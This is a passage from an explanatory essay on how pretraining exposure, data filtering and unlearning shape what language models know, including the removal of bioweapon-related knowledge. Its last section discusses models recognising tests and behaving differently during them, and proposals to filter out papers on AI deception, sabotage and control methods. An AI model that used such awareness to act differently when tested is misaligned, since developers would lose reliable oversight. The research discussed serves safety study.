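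The study can't show what happens when no document states a fact. The researchers discarded every question if they found no document containing both names, because they thought a count of zero was probably an error in their name-matching software. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the questions most likely to reveal inference. Their counts were also rough. In a hand-checked sample, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

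Newer studies count exposure in fully open corpora. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, far above their overall score. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind two OLMo models and asked the models which of two people, places or products was more popular. The larger model's rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts, but only 0.31 among the rarest names. Part of that drop occurs because the full sample also included very common names, which are easy to tell apart from very rare ones. The study also tested judgments of popularity rather than knowledge of facts.

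Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. Models have since grown, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge.

### Facts that a count would miss

If models infer facts across documents, counting the documents that state a fact would be the least reliable guide to whether a model knows it for facts that follow a widespread pattern. For example, a model that has learned that Parisians speak French can be right about a particular Parisian's language even if no document mentions it.

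A count also fails for facts that follow from two others. Suppose a corpus gives the birth years of a million people. About 500 billion questions about which of two people is older can be answered from those years, but the documents state almost none of the answers. A model that can recall two years and compare them would answer most of these questions, although the count predicts that it would answer almost none. Frontier models can now combine many pairs of facts without writing out the steps, so this error matters in practice.

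The model may combine these facts only when someone asks, in which case it inferred nothing during pretraining. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what users can get out of a model, but it matters more for removing knowledge. Deleting one of the birth years is enough to block an answer that the model works out on request, while a conclusion already stored during pretraining could survive that deletion.

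For a latent like one chef's departure, which pretraining has little reason to infer, a count is probably still a good guide.

### Filtering hazardous material

Some developers remove hazardous material before pretraining. Their results provide indirect evidence about whether models infer hidden structure across documents, because a model that could reconstruct the missing information from the remaining text would still do well on tests of it.

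In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with a public benchmark of related but fairly harmless questions. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, about 8% of the web documents. In a milder version, a classifier restored about half of the documents flagged in the final stage of training.

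Always choosing the longest of the benchmark's four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

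| Topic and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.2% | 34.7% (strict), 33.9% (milder) | About half |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.3% | About 25% | Nearly all |
| All four kinds of weapon, options shown | 33.7% | 30.8% | A third |

Neither experiment found a clear loss of general ability.

The filtered biology models still scored about nine points above chance when the answer options were shown. The same models fell to chance when the options were hidden, so comparing the options probably accounts for much of the remaining score, though the models might have inferred some answers from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues also found that training models on deliberately false versions of the biology documents often raised their scores. They suspect that familiarity with the vocabulary made the models better at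 exploiting the test. A score somewhat above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the facts, whether by inference or by memory.

The test with hidden options could also miss a small amount of inference, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36%. In Anthropic's experiment, two-thirds of the above-chance score remained after filtering. Shortcuts, documents the classifier missed and inference from neighbouring subjects could all have contributed to this, and the results don't show how much each one did.

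The strict biology filter was also very broad. On one labelled test set, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. It therefore removed a lot of ordinary biology, including text that might have supported an inference. The low scores show that these models couldn't reconstruct the knowledge after losing much of the surrounding subject, but not what would happen if a developer deleted only the explicit statements.

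### Does filtering weaken as models grow?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. If larger models were much better at filling gaps from the remaining text, it should have become less effective. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One filter removed whole documents, and another removed individual medical tokens but kept the rest of the document.

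An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match the largest model trained with token filtering. Both ratios grew with model size. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that scale quickly undoes filtering, but it has two important limits. The largest model was very small by current standards, and the filters targeted medicine as a whole, so they removed many hints along with the direct statements. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looked for the relevant knowledge, and that some text improves a capability without containing it.

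### How far to trust a corpus audit

These results considerably support the view that checking what a corpus states is nearly enough. Counts predict fairly well what trivia a model knows, and broad filters bring small models close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes it. They found filtering much less effective against tendencies that don't require precise information, such as complying with harmful requests. That fits the compression argument, because a tendency can affect a lot of text, whereas a technical detail appears in very little.

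The opposing view is that an audit measures the wrong thing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues formally that complete filtering makes a model's weights independent of the removed data, but that the remaining data can still support the same task. The filtered biology models had lost the facts, but they still did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A low score on direct questions can't rule out that a stronger model might find the missing facts with a search tool or work them out in a long chain of thought.

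For specialised facts and small models that answer directly, the first view is better supported. These experiments provide very little evidence either way about frontier models that can reason at length, and outsiders rarely get to audit such models. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the leading companies reveal little about their pretraining.

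Even someone with the full corpus can miss direct evidence in it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents. An audit that labeled each document by language would have classified those pages as English, so the model's French might have looked like an impressive inference.

### Confining knowledge instead of deleting it

Because filters miss things, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried a method that tolerates such mistakes. They reserved a small share of the network's weights for the subject they wanted to remove. Text labelled as about that subject could change only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with an uncertain label could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved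 weights to zero.

In one test, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. Filtering Spanish out of the training data quickly became less effective when the filter missed a little of it. The new method remained more effective because even unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish.

They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, though training took about 6% more compute. The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its lost performance, about as many as after strict filtering. After a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model, it needed 13 million.

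The method might also remove some of what a model infers. If a page that only hints at a biological fact mainly changes the reserved weights, removing those weights will also remove what the model learned from the page. But the hint could instead change weights used for chemistry or everyday language. The Spanish test doesn't show which would happen, because the unlabelled text was still plainly Spanish.

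### Forgetting a fact but keeping the evidence

Developers may also want to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call machine unlearning. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) defines unlearning as matching a model retrained without the removed data. Suppose a developer removes the newspaper report about the chef, but a model retrained without it would still infer her departure from the reviews. By this definition, the unlearned model should have that knowledge too, but someone who wanted the fact removed would consider that a failure.

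Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget*, used the stricter standard. They applied five unlearning methods to two open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, targeting 200 facts in each. They then tested which related facts each model still retained. OpenAI's o4-mini received those facts and rated how confidently it could infer the target from them.

In one case, a model seemed to have forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to a property company and that company to the building as its owner, so o4-mini could infer the missing connection. When the researchers took related facts into account, measured unlearning was at least 20% lower for most combinations of model and method, and over 30% lower for more than half.

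Some of these large percentages describe small absolute changes. One 74% drop was from 0.027 to 0.007, on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, so the method had caused little forgetting even before the drop. The study also used o4-mini to make the inferences, so it shows that the models kept enough evidence to reconstruct a fact, but not that they could do so themselves.

More thorough forgetting also changed the model's answers about facts that should have stayed intact. One method scored 0.96 for forgetting the target facts and 0.90 when related facts were counted too, but the model gave the same answers as before to only about 18% of questions about neighbouring facts.

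Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit this damage. Their example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the *Harry Potter* books, are siblings. A model could infer this from their shared father, Arthur, or their shared mother, Molly. To block both routes, a developer has to delete one fact from each, such as who Ron's father is and who his mother is. Their method searches for the set of deletions that blocks every known route with the least loss, counting a fact as a greater loss if the model is more confident in it.

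They tested this on models with 27 and 31 billion weights. They found the routes using both the models' answers and names decoded from the models' activations, which revealed routes that the answers did not. This is a practical case of a model encoding useful information that doesn't appear in its answers. The method can block only the routes it finds, and it also makes the model forget true, harmless facts about Ron's parents.

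### Private facts in scattered records

Deleting a page about a person raises the same problem. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a reader could infer that someone is a chief executive from reports that the person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. A reader might similarly infer an illness from a change in working hours, a charity run and a question on a cooking forum. Deleting the one page that names the illness would leave those records in place.

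A model is no more likely to infer the illness during pretraining than to infer a chef's departure. The greater risk is that someone collects the records, puts them in a prompt and asks the model what they imply. Removing the records from the training corpus wouldn't prevent that.

Deleting every record about a person does not change the guesses a model makes about them from general patterns. A model may guess someone's religion from a surname and a home town, for example, because it has learned how the three go together in other people. These guesses will often be wrong about people who don't fit the pattern. To separate such guesses from inference about an individual, researchers could compare a model's accuracy on people whose records were in its corpus with its accuracy on similar people whose records were not.

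### What a model knows about its own tests

Developers also want to limit what a model knows about how they train and test it, since a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, because a model could apply those descriptions through out-of-context reasoning. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work to measure how much pretraining text discusses AI safety, including methods for testing and controlling models. O'Brien hopes to train models without that text and see how their behaviour changes.

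Counting explicit statements is probably a worse guide to what models know about how developers test them than to what they know about private facts. The way developers test models affects research papers, computer code, benchmark questions, news reports and forum posts. A model could learn from these which features tend to appear together in a test, even if no page lists them. The compression argument gives a reason to expect models to learn a latent variable that affects so many kinds of document.

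Filtering that text might not stop models from recognising tests either. Rathi and Radford found that probes could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in their filtered models as in unfiltered ones, even though the filtered models knew very little medicine. They suspect that the models had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without any text about AI testing might likewise single out a test prompt because it looks unfamiliar.
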